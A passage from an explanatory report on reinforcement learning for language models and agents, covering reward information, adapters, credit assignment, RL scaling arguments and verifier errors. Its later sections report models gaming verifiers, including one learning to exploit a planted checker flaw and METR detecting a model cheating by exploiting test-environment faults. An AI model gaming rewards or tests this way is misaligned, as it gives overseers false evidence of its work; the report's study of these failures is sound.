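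Seeing the right answer, by contrast, supplies $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is largest when $p$ is smallest. A model that guesses one token at random out of 100,000 would get over 16 bits from seeing the correct token, but only about 0.0002 bits on average from learning whether its guess was right. If each tenfold rise in the success rate took about the same compute, a model trained by RL alone would spend most of its training near the bottom of the table.

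### What pretraining changes

Pretraining moves the model up the table before RL begins. Karpathy's Universe agent had no pretraining and pressed keys more or less at random. He told Patel that he was skeptical of training agents on games, as OpenAI was then doing, and wanted an agent that could do computer work like an accountant's. But he said rewards were so rare that the project could have used a huge amount of computing without getting anywhere.

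Suppose a web task takes five correct clicks and every page offers 20 things to click. Random clicking succeeds once in 3.2 million attempts, so about one in 400,000 groups of eight attempts contains a success. A language model can read the labels, and if it picks the right one 70% of the time, it completes the task in 17% of attempts, and 77% of groups contain a success.

A low average score at the start doesn't always prevent learning. In SciWorld, a text simulator of science experiments, Xi and colleagues used RL to raise a model's score from 1.5 to 50.5. Despite the low starting average, some tasks may have been much easier than others. Their framework also allows rewards between 0 and 1, so an attempt could earn partial reward without finishing the task.

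Because the formula is symmetrical, an agent that succeeds 99% of the time yields as little information per attempt as one that succeeds 1% of the time. Ord points out that this could make it expensive to train agents to the reliability that many practical uses, such as handling payments, require.

Pretraining therefore explains why RL works on language models when it failed on Universe, but not why one bit per attempt is enough. Even a model with the ideal success rate learns at most one bit from the reward for a long attempt.

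### Fewer bits about the right thing

Much of what a model learns from pretraining doesn't help much with any particular job. Ord himself gives the example of a hasty comment's exact wording on a discussion board. But whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) uses this to explain how RL and SFT differ. A demonstration of the date fix supplies a target for every token, including the variable names, the comments and the order in which the programmer opened the files. It doesn't mark which of these mattered, so the model has to learn them all. In RL, the eight attempts at the bug differ in many ways, and their pass/fail results, with two passes, convey at most $8 \times H(0.25) \approx 6.5$ bits. But over many groups, the features that help a patch pass keep turning up in attempts with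 high rewards, so their effects add up, while features that make no difference appear in passes and failures alike, so their effects cancel.

Some earlier results fit this account. Kim and colleagues' small model gained far more from RL than from fine-tuning on its own correct answers, even though fine-tuning gave it a target for every token. The comparison is not decisive, because the model had written those tokens itself, so the only outside information in both cases was which answers were correct. Imitating a good teacher can also work extremely well, as it did for Song and colleagues' coding model, so some of the extra bits in a demonstration are clearly useful.

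### How little storage the training needs

If RL teaches a model only a few bits, a small number of trainable parameters should be enough to store them. Thinking Machines Lab tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Each weight matrix $W$ becomes $W + \gamma BA$, where $\gamma$ is a constant and $B$ and $A$ together contain far fewer numbers than $W$. At rank 1, the smallest setting, $B$ is a single column and $A$ is a single row.

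The experiments trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. The rewards for these 320,000 attempts carried at most 320,000 bits of information. A rank-1 adapter for this model has about three million parameters, which should be ample, and training it worked as well as training all eight billion of the model's parameters. In supervised training, by contrast, small adapters fell behind once the dataset was too big for them. R1-Zero's RL run had 5.3 million attempts, so at most one bit each, its rewards would fit in about 0.7 megabytes. The article predicts that a small adapter could reproduce R1-Zero, but reports no test of this.

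The article also sketches a proof that the limit applies to the update itself. A policy-gradient update is the direction that makes a rollout more likely, multiplied by the advantage. If a model answers a mathematics problem in one go, anyone could work out that direction without knowing the reward. Whatever the update $G$ reveals about the reward function $R$ must therefore come from the advantage $A$, which is a single number:

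$$I(G;R \mid \text{history}) \le H(A).$$

The left side is the information the update carries about the reward, given everything that came before. If every attempt is certain to fail, the advantage is always zero, so both sides are zero and the model learns nothing.

The proof fits agents less well. An agent that runs the tests halfway through a rollout sees part of what will determine its reward, and its later actions depend on what it saw, so the direction of the update is no longer independent of the reward. It is unclear how much of this extra information ends up in the weights. The article adds that the limit may hold only for policy gradients, and that training an agent to predict its observations, which is close to what Sutton and LeCun want, might teach it more from each attempt.

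Morris and colleagues shrank the adapter much further, to as little as one trained number. The table shows the percentage of school problems in GSM8K that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved correctly.

| Parameters trained | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 76 |
| 13 | 83 | 91 |
| 120 | 84 | 95 |

The adapter's 13 parameters take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. The training run went through 7,500 problems three times, making four attempts at each problem every time, for a total of 90,000 attempts. At one bit per attempt, the rewards could convey more than 400 times as much information as the adapter could hold, which was plenty for this task.

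The task may have been easy, though. The paper also cites a score of 88.2% for the same untrained model on the same benchmark, so the 76% may partly reflect how the questions were posed or the answers graded. The average across six mathematics benchmarks is more convincing. Training 13 parameters raised it from 40.3% to 50.1%, and training all 7.6 billion raised it to 55.2%.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer answers. That agrees with Yue and colleagues' view that RL mostly brings out existing abilities. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters to reach the same performance, and Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. The figure of 13 therefore reflects how close Qwen already was to that performance more than how much there is to learn in mathematics.

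None of these adapter experiments involved an agent with tools. An agent that has to memorise how an unfamiliar program works would need many more bits, unless it can read the documentation as it works, as the AppWorld agent did. Ord guesses that training on so little information per attempt brings large gains on the tasks a laboratory trains on and few elsewhere. A later section covers the evidence.

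### Tasks that could go either way

Developers can get at most one bit of information from a pass or fail, but they can avoid using attempts on tasks whose outcome is almost certain. In the RAGEN experiments, Wang and colleagues measured how much the rewards varied between attempts at each task and trained only on the tasks that varied most. With PPO on FrozenLake, keeping the top 75% of tasks delayed the collapse of training from step 100 to step 140, and keeping the top 50% prevented it. The benefit was smaller with GRPO.

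A drop in the variation in rewards is also an early warning of collapse. In one FrozenLake run, the variation dropped sharply at step 40, when the agent was performing near its peak. The average reward didn't collapse until about step 90, when the gradients also spiked. After such a spike, even a small update could change the model drastically, and recovery was unlikely. The paper calls this pattern the Echo Trap because the model keeps repeating phrases that once earned a reward.

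A task on which every attempt scores the same can still do harm, even though its advantages are all zero. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Many training runs add two terms to the objective. One penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, and the other encourages it to keep its output varied. Neither depends on whether the agent succeeds. When the researchers sorted tasks into six groups by the variation in their rewards, the part of the update from rewards grew steadily with the variation, while the part from the two extra terms stayed the same. On tasks with little variation, the extra terms therefore dominate the update, and they push the model the same way whatever the task.

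The result can be reasoning that no longer depends on the problem. An agent might respond to both the date bug and a hotel bill with the same remarks about looking carefully and going step by step. Entropy, the usual warning sign, misses this because it measures how much the text varies between attempts at one task, and a model can word empty remarks in many ways. *RAGEN-2* tests whether the reasoning can be matched to the task it came from. The model calculates how likely the text would be under each of, say, 64 prompts, and the test measures how often the true prompt gives the highest likelihood. For generic reasoning, this happens about 1.6% of the time, the rate expected by chance.

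A measure of this kind had a correlation of 0.39 with final performance, which makes it useful but far from reliable as a forecast. The correlations for entropy were slightly negative. Training on the tasks with the most variation again helped in planning, mathematics, web navigation and running code. Removing the penalty for moving away from the starting model had also helped in the original RAGEN experiments, as we would expect if this explanation is right.

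Filtering removes the tasks that the model never solves, but Chen and colleagues widened the range of mathematics problems their model could solve by training on such tasks. Tasks of medium difficulty make the best use of each attempt, but they may not be the best way to extend what a model can do.

### Short attempts first

A longer attempt takes more compute, and its one reward has to cover more actions. Xi and colleagues compared different turn limits while training an agent to search. With up to ten turns, the agent improved quickly and then collapsed. With up to five, training was stable but soon stopped improving. So they started with a low limit and raised it in stages, letting the agent first learn to do simple things reliably. This produced a higher final reward than either fixed limit and used less compute.

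The table shows final scores for the seven-billion-parameter model, in percent.

| Environment | Before RL | RL with a fixed limit | RL with a rising limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | 9.8 | 22 | 26 |
| Search questions | 18.8 | 34 | 38.3 |
| TextCraft (a crafting game) | 42 | 89 | 91 |

RL made a large difference, but the evidence that the rising limit helped is weaker. Judging by the percentages, the WebArena test had about 50 tasks and TextCraft about 100, so the rising limit added two successes on each. On the search questions it added about 17 out of 400, which could still be luck. The paper's text also gives 16% for the fixed-limit agent on WebArena, while its table gives 22%. The training curves support the method better than the final scores do, and Yang and colleagues' web agent also did better when its limit rose from 15 steps to 30.

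RL helped more in simulated worlds with clear rules than on websites. Xi and colleagues attribute the difference to how easily an agent can find a successful route by trial and error, which fits the argument about success rates.

The number of actions within a turn also matters. Wang and colleagues varied how many moves their agent could plan per turn in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. It solved 12% of the puzzles with one move per turn, 34% with up to six, and 22% with up to seven. They think a long series of moves without feedback adds noise.

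### Dividing the reward among the turns

A single reward per attempt can't distinguish success through good reasoning from lucky success. During 200 steps of training on Sokoban, the reasoning that Wang and colleagues' agent wrote shrank from 307 tokens to 90, and some of what remained described things that were not on the board. An agent trained without written reasoning did about as well. On a one-turn gambling task, the agent with written reasoning succeeded every time, compared with 81% of the time for the agent without it. Wang and colleagues conclude that long tasks need rewards that take account of the reasoning, but they tested only a small penalty for answers in the wrong format.

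Partial credit is the simplest way to make a reward more informative, and it worked in AppWorld, where the agent earned a share of the reward for each test it passed. Ord notes that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory convey 32 bits, but he doubts a model could extract more than a few useful bits.

Another approach keeps the final reward and divides it among the turns. *TRACE* (2026) cuts a rollout at each tool call and assigns credit to the pieces. One standard way to assign the credit is to estimate the chance of success, $V(h_t)$, from the history at each point, and to give each turn the change that it caused:

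$$c_t = V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t).$$

With invented estimates for one successful attempt at the date bug, the credit might look like this:

| What the agent does | Chance of success afterwards | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Receives the bug report | 0.25 | – |
| Finds the faulty function | 0.40 | +0.15 |
| Makes an edit that breaks the year 1900 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Runs the tests and sees the failure | 0.50 | +0.20 |
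| Corrects the edit | 0.95 | +0.45 |
| Submits a patch that passes | 1.00 | +0.05 |

The credits add up to 0.75, the difference between this attempt's reward of 1 and the group average of 0.25. This method discourages the bad edit, which GRPO would reward as much as the correction.

But nobody knows $V$. A developer could estimate it by restarting the agent from each point, but eight restarts from each of the four points between the first and last rows would take 32 more partial attempts to analyse a single rollout. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) counts 56 methods for assigning credit in language models. Some train a second network to estimate $V$ for each turn, some reward a turn for the information gained, and some use the final result to judge earlier actions. The number of competing methods suggests that none has yet proved clearly best.

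*VETTA* (2026) assigns credit both to turns and to the tokens within them. In one example from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the agent has to look at a book under a desk lamp. It goes to the desk (an advantage of 1.494), picks up the book (2.348) and switches on the lamp (1.875). Within the last turn, the word "desklamp" gets an extra 0.421, bringing it to 2.296. In the turn before, "take" gains 0.180 and "from" loses 0.695, although the command for picking up the book requires both words. There is no obvious reason for "from" to get less credit, and a single successful example can't show whether dividing credit among tokens this way is right.

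The RAGEN experiments are a better test because they compare PPO, which estimates future reward with a critic, with GRPO, which doesn't. Wang and colleagues found that PPO scored higher and collapsed later than GRPO on Sokoban and the gambling task. On FrozenLake, where the agent sometimes slips in a random direction, GRPO was more stable, probably because a critic has difficulty learning the chance of success from a given square. When Zhu and colleagues rewarded individual steps on FrozenLake, they avoided this problem by using a program to calculate the value of each move.

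## How much of the gain comes from reinforcement learning, and how it scales

A lab that releases a better agent has usually changed several things at once. It may have pretrained a better base model, run more RL, let the agent use more tokens on each task, or improved the harness. Public scores show only the combined effect of these changes. For example, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the company rebuilt its pretraining and can now match the model's predecessor, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. The same release also introduced a new RL system, a penalty on long reasoning, and a mode in which several agents work in parallel.

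The harness is the easiest of the four to isolate, because outsiders can run the same model in two different harnesses. In *daVinci-Env* (2026), the larger of two models solved 66.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified with the SWE-agent harness and 65.0% with OpenHands, while the smaller solved 62.4% and 59.8%. The difference can be much larger. Kimi K2.5's scores in Cursor's harness and in its own developer's harness were eight points apart, and a later section describes an even larger gap on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles.

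To separate the other three, a researcher needs the model as it was just before RL, and laboratories seldom release it.

### Splitting the gain from one reasoning model

In October 2025, Ord still tried to separate the gain from RL from the gain from longer reasoning, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with an older version of Claude that he assumed was its base model. The reasoning model can work with different limits on its reasoning, and its scores rise as it uses more tokens. The gap between the two models' scores when both use the same number of tokens per question is the gain from RL. The reasoning model's further improvement as it uses more tokens comes from reasoning for longer.

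| Benchmark | Gain at the same number of tokens | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The reasoning on MATH was up to 30 times as long, so each answer cost up to 30 times as much. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had studied the same two models and credited RL with about half the gain. They used the reasoning model's scores with its thinking switched off, but it still wrote about twice as much as the older model, which Ord's method corrects for. Ord's assumption that the base model stayed the same could be wrong, but if Anthropic had improved it, RL's share of the gain would be even smaller.

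A more basic objection is that the gain can't simply be divided between RL and the extra tokens, because the tokens would have helped little without RL. Ord's split uses results for the older model with short answers and for the reasoning model with short and long answers, but not for the older model with 30 times as many tokens. If, in the extreme case, those tokens would not have helped the older model at all, the split on MATH depends on which a developer adds first. Adding RL first yields 6 points from RL and then 28 from the tokens, while adding the tokens first yields nothing from them and then 34 points from RL. RL's share of the same total is 18% in the first case and 100% in the second, and there is no arithmetical reason to prefer either order.

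Ord agrees that RL made the longer reasoning useful. He cares about the split because a developer pays for training once but pays for tokens every time someone uses the model. His percentages are more useful for estimating the cost of the improvement than for identifying its cause.

### Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts

Later that month, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord examined what happens when a developer adds more RL. OpenAI had announced o1 with two charts of its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. One plots accuracy against the compute used for RL, and the other against the compute used to answer. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, but both axes are logarithmic and span a factor of about 100.

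Over that hundredfold range, o1's accuracy rose from roughly 20% to 80% with more compute for answering, but only from about 33% to 66% with more RL. Ord describes the RL line as almost exactly half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute, compared with 100 times as much compute for answering. A rise of 33 points per hundredfold increase implies about 4,300 times, but the readings are too rough to distinguish that from 10,000. The larger figure fits a chart from the launch of o3, where accuracy rises from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

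By the same rule, ten times as much RL improves performance about as much as using three times as many tokens per answer. Ord finds this pattern between o1 and o3, and between o3 and GPT-5 on GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench. The GPT-5 comparison supports the rule only weakly because he infers the extra RL from the result, and OpenAI may also have changed many other things.

Ord then makes a bolder estimate of how much RL compute would match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Earlier work suggests that a similar improvement would take about 1,000 times more inference compute, which Ord's rule converts to 1,000,000 times more RL compute. The calculation magnifies any error in the earlier steps, so it supports little more than the conclusion that the increase would be very large.

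Ord argues that scaling up RL still took little compute for what it gained, because RL started so small. The table shows how much compute a tenfold increase takes from different starting points.

| RL compute relative to pretraining | Total training compute relative to pretraining | Effect of ten times more RL on the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 2 | 5.5 times |
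| 1,000% | 11 | 9.2 times |

If Ord's straight line holds, each row brings about the same improvement. A chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had already reached the third row, and Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. He expected that another tenfold increase might bring one more jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5, and that after this RL could no longer be scaled cheaply. DeepSeek's reported RL budget of just over 10% of pretraining would leave it one more fairly cheap increase.

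### What the charts leave out

The RL charts cover two models from one company on versions of one mathematics test, without tools or an environment. No comparable public chart shows how the RL behind a leading coding agent scales. There is some evidence that the other half of Ord's comparison, the value of extra tokens, applies to agents. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gave four agent systems increasingly large budgets on four benchmarks. The agents' work kept improving, but eventually each tenfold increase in budget brought at most a constant gain. Past a certain point, starting new attempts helped more than extending the current one.

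It is also unclear why the RL line is so flat. Ord links the flatness to how little information each attempt provides. But if RL needed 10,000 times more compute for every gain, its line would shift to the right without changing slope. The slope would be better explained by attempts getting longer during training. Suppose their length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, as the length of R1-Zero's answers roughly did. Compute then grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times the steps. If performance depends on the logarithm of the steps, that alone halves the slope. Developers can limit how long attempts get, so some of the poor scaling may be avoidable.

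Meta's results suggest that RL doesn't help only by making answers longer. Meta penalised long reasoning during RL, and on AIME the model first improved by reasoning for longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its reasoning again and improved further. Meta gives no figures for this pattern.

### Epoch's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) is a longer reply to Ord. Epoch AI agrees that if a model can already solve a task by using more tokens, doing so is often more efficient than more RL training, and that much of RL's benefit comes through longer outputs. But it says RL has also made some tasks possible that no amount of extra computation would have solved before, including many of the long tasks used by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems.

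Its main disagreement is about how long the high costs last. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch estimates, very roughly, that costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when an AI system first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

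Epoch warns that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of the cheaper models, many of which were distilled from larger ones. Falling prices are also only a partial answer to Ord's argument, because they make existing capabilities affordable, but laboratories still have to pay to develop new ones at the frontier.

Epoch calls the RL data thin as well. Ord had to read slopes from a few points on charts without numbers, and OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was a small part of the total. A better algorithm can also change the slope. Epoch points to a recipe called ScaleRL, whose slope was more than twice GRPO's on comparable benchmarks, though at much lower compute than OpenAI used. Doubling the slope of Ord's line would reduce the factor of 10,000 to 100.

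### A curve with a ceiling

ScaleRL comes from a controlled study that used over 400,000 GPU-hours. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained mostly on mathematics and described the success rate $R$ after an amount of compute $C$ with an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting success rate, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. For ScaleRL on an eight-billion-parameter model, the fitted ceiling was 61% and varied by about two points across three repeated runs.

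Suppose the model starts with a 20% success rate and $B$ is 1 (both numbers are invented). At a tenth of $C_{\text{mid}}$, the model succeeds 23.7% of the time. Ten times more compute raises that to 40.5%, and another tenfold increase raises it to 57.3%, a gain of 16.8 points each time. The next tenfold increase adds only 3.3 points. Someone who had seen only the first three results would draw a straight line through them and expect the gains to continue. Ord also thinks OpenAI's lines are probably the middle of an S-curve.

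Khatri and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000 hours. However, they measured success on 1,000 problems held out from the training collection, which is easier to predict than performance on new kinds of work.

The ceiling depends on the model and the training recipe. In one comparison, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Longer outputs slowed early progress but also raised the ceiling, and a larger model outperformed the small one using a sixth of the RL compute. A better base model and more tokens change how much RL can achieve, which is another reason the gains from different sources can't simply be added together.

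Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess to measure how pretraining and RL interact. They pretrained small models on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning, and then trained them with RL on puzzles, in 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. The pretraining loss predicted how well a model would do after a given amount of RL. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster during RL. As the total budget grew, the best share for RL grew too, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. In a language model trained on mathematical text, longer pretraining also went with faster improvement during RL. If these results hold for large models, a laboratory that improves its pretraining will get faster gains from RL without changing its RL methods.

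Shen and colleagues also caution that nobody can estimate a ceiling reliably until a run begins to level off. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both an S-curve, which levels off, and a straight line (against the logarithm of compute) to the first 200 steps of two runs, and the two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. When they continued to step 350, almost doubling the compute, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code started to level off. Predictions held up well for mathematics but were less reliable for coding and planning. Forecasting the next doubling of a stable run seems reasonable, but forecasting across Ord's million-fold increase, which is about 20 doublings, seems less so.

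### Curves for agents

Khatri and colleagues left agents to future work. The nearest equivalent is *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, which ran RL on models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and varied the training data. It defines the loss as $L = -\log p$, where $p$ is the success rate on held-out tasks, and fits

$$L(D) = K D^{-\alpha} + L_\infty,$$

where $D$ is the number of environments, tasks or repeated rollouts. The loss can't fall below $L_\infty$, so success can't exceed $e^{-L_\infty}$. A floor of 0.5, for instance, would mean a ceiling of 61%.

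For an eight-billion-parameter model solving mathematics problems with Python, the exponent $\alpha$ was 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for rollouts. Doubling the number of environments therefore removes about 25% of the loss above the floor, compared with 16% for tasks and 7% for rollouts. Two runs with the same number of tokens and the same compute ended 14 points apart because they divided their data differently. On coding tasks, replacing 64 variants of one repository with eight variants of each of eight repositories raised success on unseen repositories from 18.0% to 26.1% at equal compute.

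The fitted laws also held for a larger model and budget. They predicted a success rate of 51.7%, and the model reached 51.3%. With the same budget spent mostly on repeated rollouts, the model reached 42.9%.

These results make charts that plot performance against RL compute alone harder to interpret, because a laboratory can get a steeper curve from the same compute by making its environments more varied. Epoch suspects this has happened since o3. Variety also has diminishing returns. In *Agent-World* (2026), increasing the number of training environments from zero to about 2,000 raised an agent's average score from 18.4% to 38.5%, with slower gains after the first 500.

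Larger studies of agents are scarce mainly because of their cost. Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, trained 849 models at Apple to find out which mixtures of tools, tasks and databases work best. They used supervised fine-tuning throughout because running RL for every setting would have been "prohibitively expensive". Their scaling law is informative about data for agents, but it gives no direct evidence of how RL scales.

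### Ord's forecast and the record of 2026

Ord expected compute to contribute less to AI progress once scaling RL was no longer cheap. So far, the broadest measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, shows no slowdown. The index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch's tables list GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, at 167 in September 2026. That is a gain of about 16 points a year, slightly above the 14 points a year that Epoch gives as the trend since September 2024.

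This counts against anyone who expected an abrupt stop in late 2025, but Ord had allowed for one more jump. The index also measures only how well a model did, not how much RL its developer ran or how many tokens it used. It could have stayed on trend because RL scaled better than Ord thought, because pretraining improved, or because of greater spending on tokens, which he said would have to replace RL. A company could also have paid for an expensive tenfold increase in RL and got roughly the modest return he predicted.

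To tell these apart, a laboratory would have to save copies of one model at several stages of RL, test each copy in the same harness with several token limits, and repeat the experiment with a better base model. The tasks would need to include agent work as well as mathematics. Ord points out that people inside the laboratories could easily do this kind of analysis. Outsiders can only compare released models, and every other improvement between those models inflates the apparent gain from RL.

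## Tasks whose success is hard to check

RL makes a model better at whatever its verifier rewards. For the date bug, the verifier rewards a patch that passes the tests, which is close to what the user wanted. For medical advice or a business plan, the developer has to find some other score, and the model will learn to raise that score whether or not its advice improves. RL's spread beyond code and search therefore depends on how well people can check other work.

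### From matching an answer to waiting for a result

| How someone checks the work | Example | What one check takes | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | Where a record company is based | Comparing two strings | Rejects a right answer in an unexpected form |
| Tests | The date bug | Running the code | Misses a fault, or demands a detail nobody asked for |
| Final state | Repaying Alice and Bob | Inspecting a database | Misses harm outside the records it inspects |
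| Written criteria | Medical advice, a research report | A language model reading the answer | Gives credit for mentioning a point, even badly |
| Expert opinion | A legal contract | A specialist's time | Undervalues an approach the expert doesn't know |
| Outcome months later | A new business | Waiting | Depends on luck and on other people |

Some parts of a task can be easy to check while others are hard. If an agent fixes a date bug, tests can show that the bug is gone, but whether the patch is readable is a matter of opinion, and nobody will know until later whether it causes trouble next year.

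The last row is the hardest for RL. Patel gave Karpathy the example of a founder who learns only after ten years whether her business worked. Even a six-month wait would be impractical, because at that pace the 90 rounds of training used for Yang and colleagues' web agent would take 45 years. A developer would have to reward something measurable sooner, such as the first week's sales, and the agent might learn to raise those at the expense of the business.

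### Mistakes in answer keys and tests

Even the checks in the top rows are imperfect. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors. Programs that match mathematical answers against an answer key almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject about 7 to 14% of correct ones, for instance because the model wrote 0.5 and the key has 1/2. On general science questions, they reject between 42 and 65% of correct answers. In formal proof, the checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement may be a wrong translation of the original problem.

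Tests can be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the benchmark behind most of the coding scores in this report. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems, out of 500, that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of at least 59.4% of those 138 problems.

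In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests accepted only one particular implementation. For one of these problems, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. For example, the tests for one problem cover three bugs in a mathematics library, only one of which is described.

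About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. OpenAI considers them extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written, so a model that hadn't seen the problems or their fixes in training would be unlikely to score much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. But every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some problems or their fixes, which must have been in its training data. This matters less for the earlier comparisons of one model before and after RL, because both versions had the same pretraining data.

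OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It later audited SWE-bench Pro too and found serious faults in about 30% of its 731 public tasks, according to NeuronFeed.

Tests can also be too lenient. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which an automated search looked for patches that were known to be wrong but still passed the tests, and found one for 28.5% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks. Asking a language model to write better tests didn't solve the problem, because 61.9% of its tests wrongly rejected the accepted fix.

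### When a wrong reward matters

A verifier doesn't have to be perfect for RL to work. Suppose that it accepts a wrong answer with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects a right one with probability $\rho^-$. A right answer then earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$, so the difference is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

RL learns from the difference between the share of right answers a checker accepts and the share of wrong answers it accepts, called $J$, because subtracting the average reward of a group of attempts removes whatever reward they have in common. On one set of mathematics problems, an answer-matching program rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so $J$ was about 0.90. A language model acting as judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a $J$ of 0.50. If those errors were random, the judge would roughly halve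 the speed of learning.

Models can learn despite many random errors in their rewards. In one experiment in the survey, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B's score still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a similar result for code, where reversing up to 15% of rewards, a whole group at a time, lowered scores by no more than two points. Tolerance varies between models, though, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong.

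A checker's errors do much more damage if the model can learn to cause them. In another experiment, researchers planted a flaw in a checker so that it accepted any answer with a certain feature. A model that reached 85.6% with the correct checker ended at 0.6% with the flawed one, because it learned to produce the feature instead of solving the problems. When a planted flaw worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it.

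GRPO reinforces this kind of reward gaming most strongly on hard tasks. Eight attempts at a task the model can't solve normally all get the same reward and so give no training signal, but if the verifier wrongly accepts one of them, that attempt gets the largest possible advantage, +2.65.

A developer may not notice that a model is gaming the verifier rather than improving, because the reward rises in both cases. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the information available during training is not, in general, enough to detect wrongly accepted answers. They propose auditing some of the answers separately and using the results to correct the training.

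The same difficulty affects tests of finished models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than with any public model it had tested in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids.

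| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same attempts. METR could calculate separate figures only because it looked for cheating. A training run with the same scoring programs and no such review would have rewarded every attempt that passed, including those that cheated. The result doesn't prove that RL taught the model to cheat, and METR thinks the prompts and the wording of the tasks also affect how often the model cheats.

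### Replacing one mark with a list of criteria

Most work has no answer key, so developers use models to grade it. The standard warning is Karpathy's example of a judge model that gave nonsense full marks. He told Patel that repeatedly retraining the judge would probably make such failures harder to find, but he wasn't sure.

Researchers have had some success in fixing the models used as judges. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that superficial patterns could get responses approved by these models, and that retraining the judges on altered examples substantially reduced the problem. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) predicts which of a judge's flaws a model will exploit, so that a developer can screen the judge before training.

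A developer can also make the judge's job easier. Instead of asking how good an answer is, the developer writes a list of criteria for each question, often called a rubric, and asks the judge which ones the answer meets. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, did this for medicine and science at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. If criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$, and $c_j$ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the simplest version of the reward is

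$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

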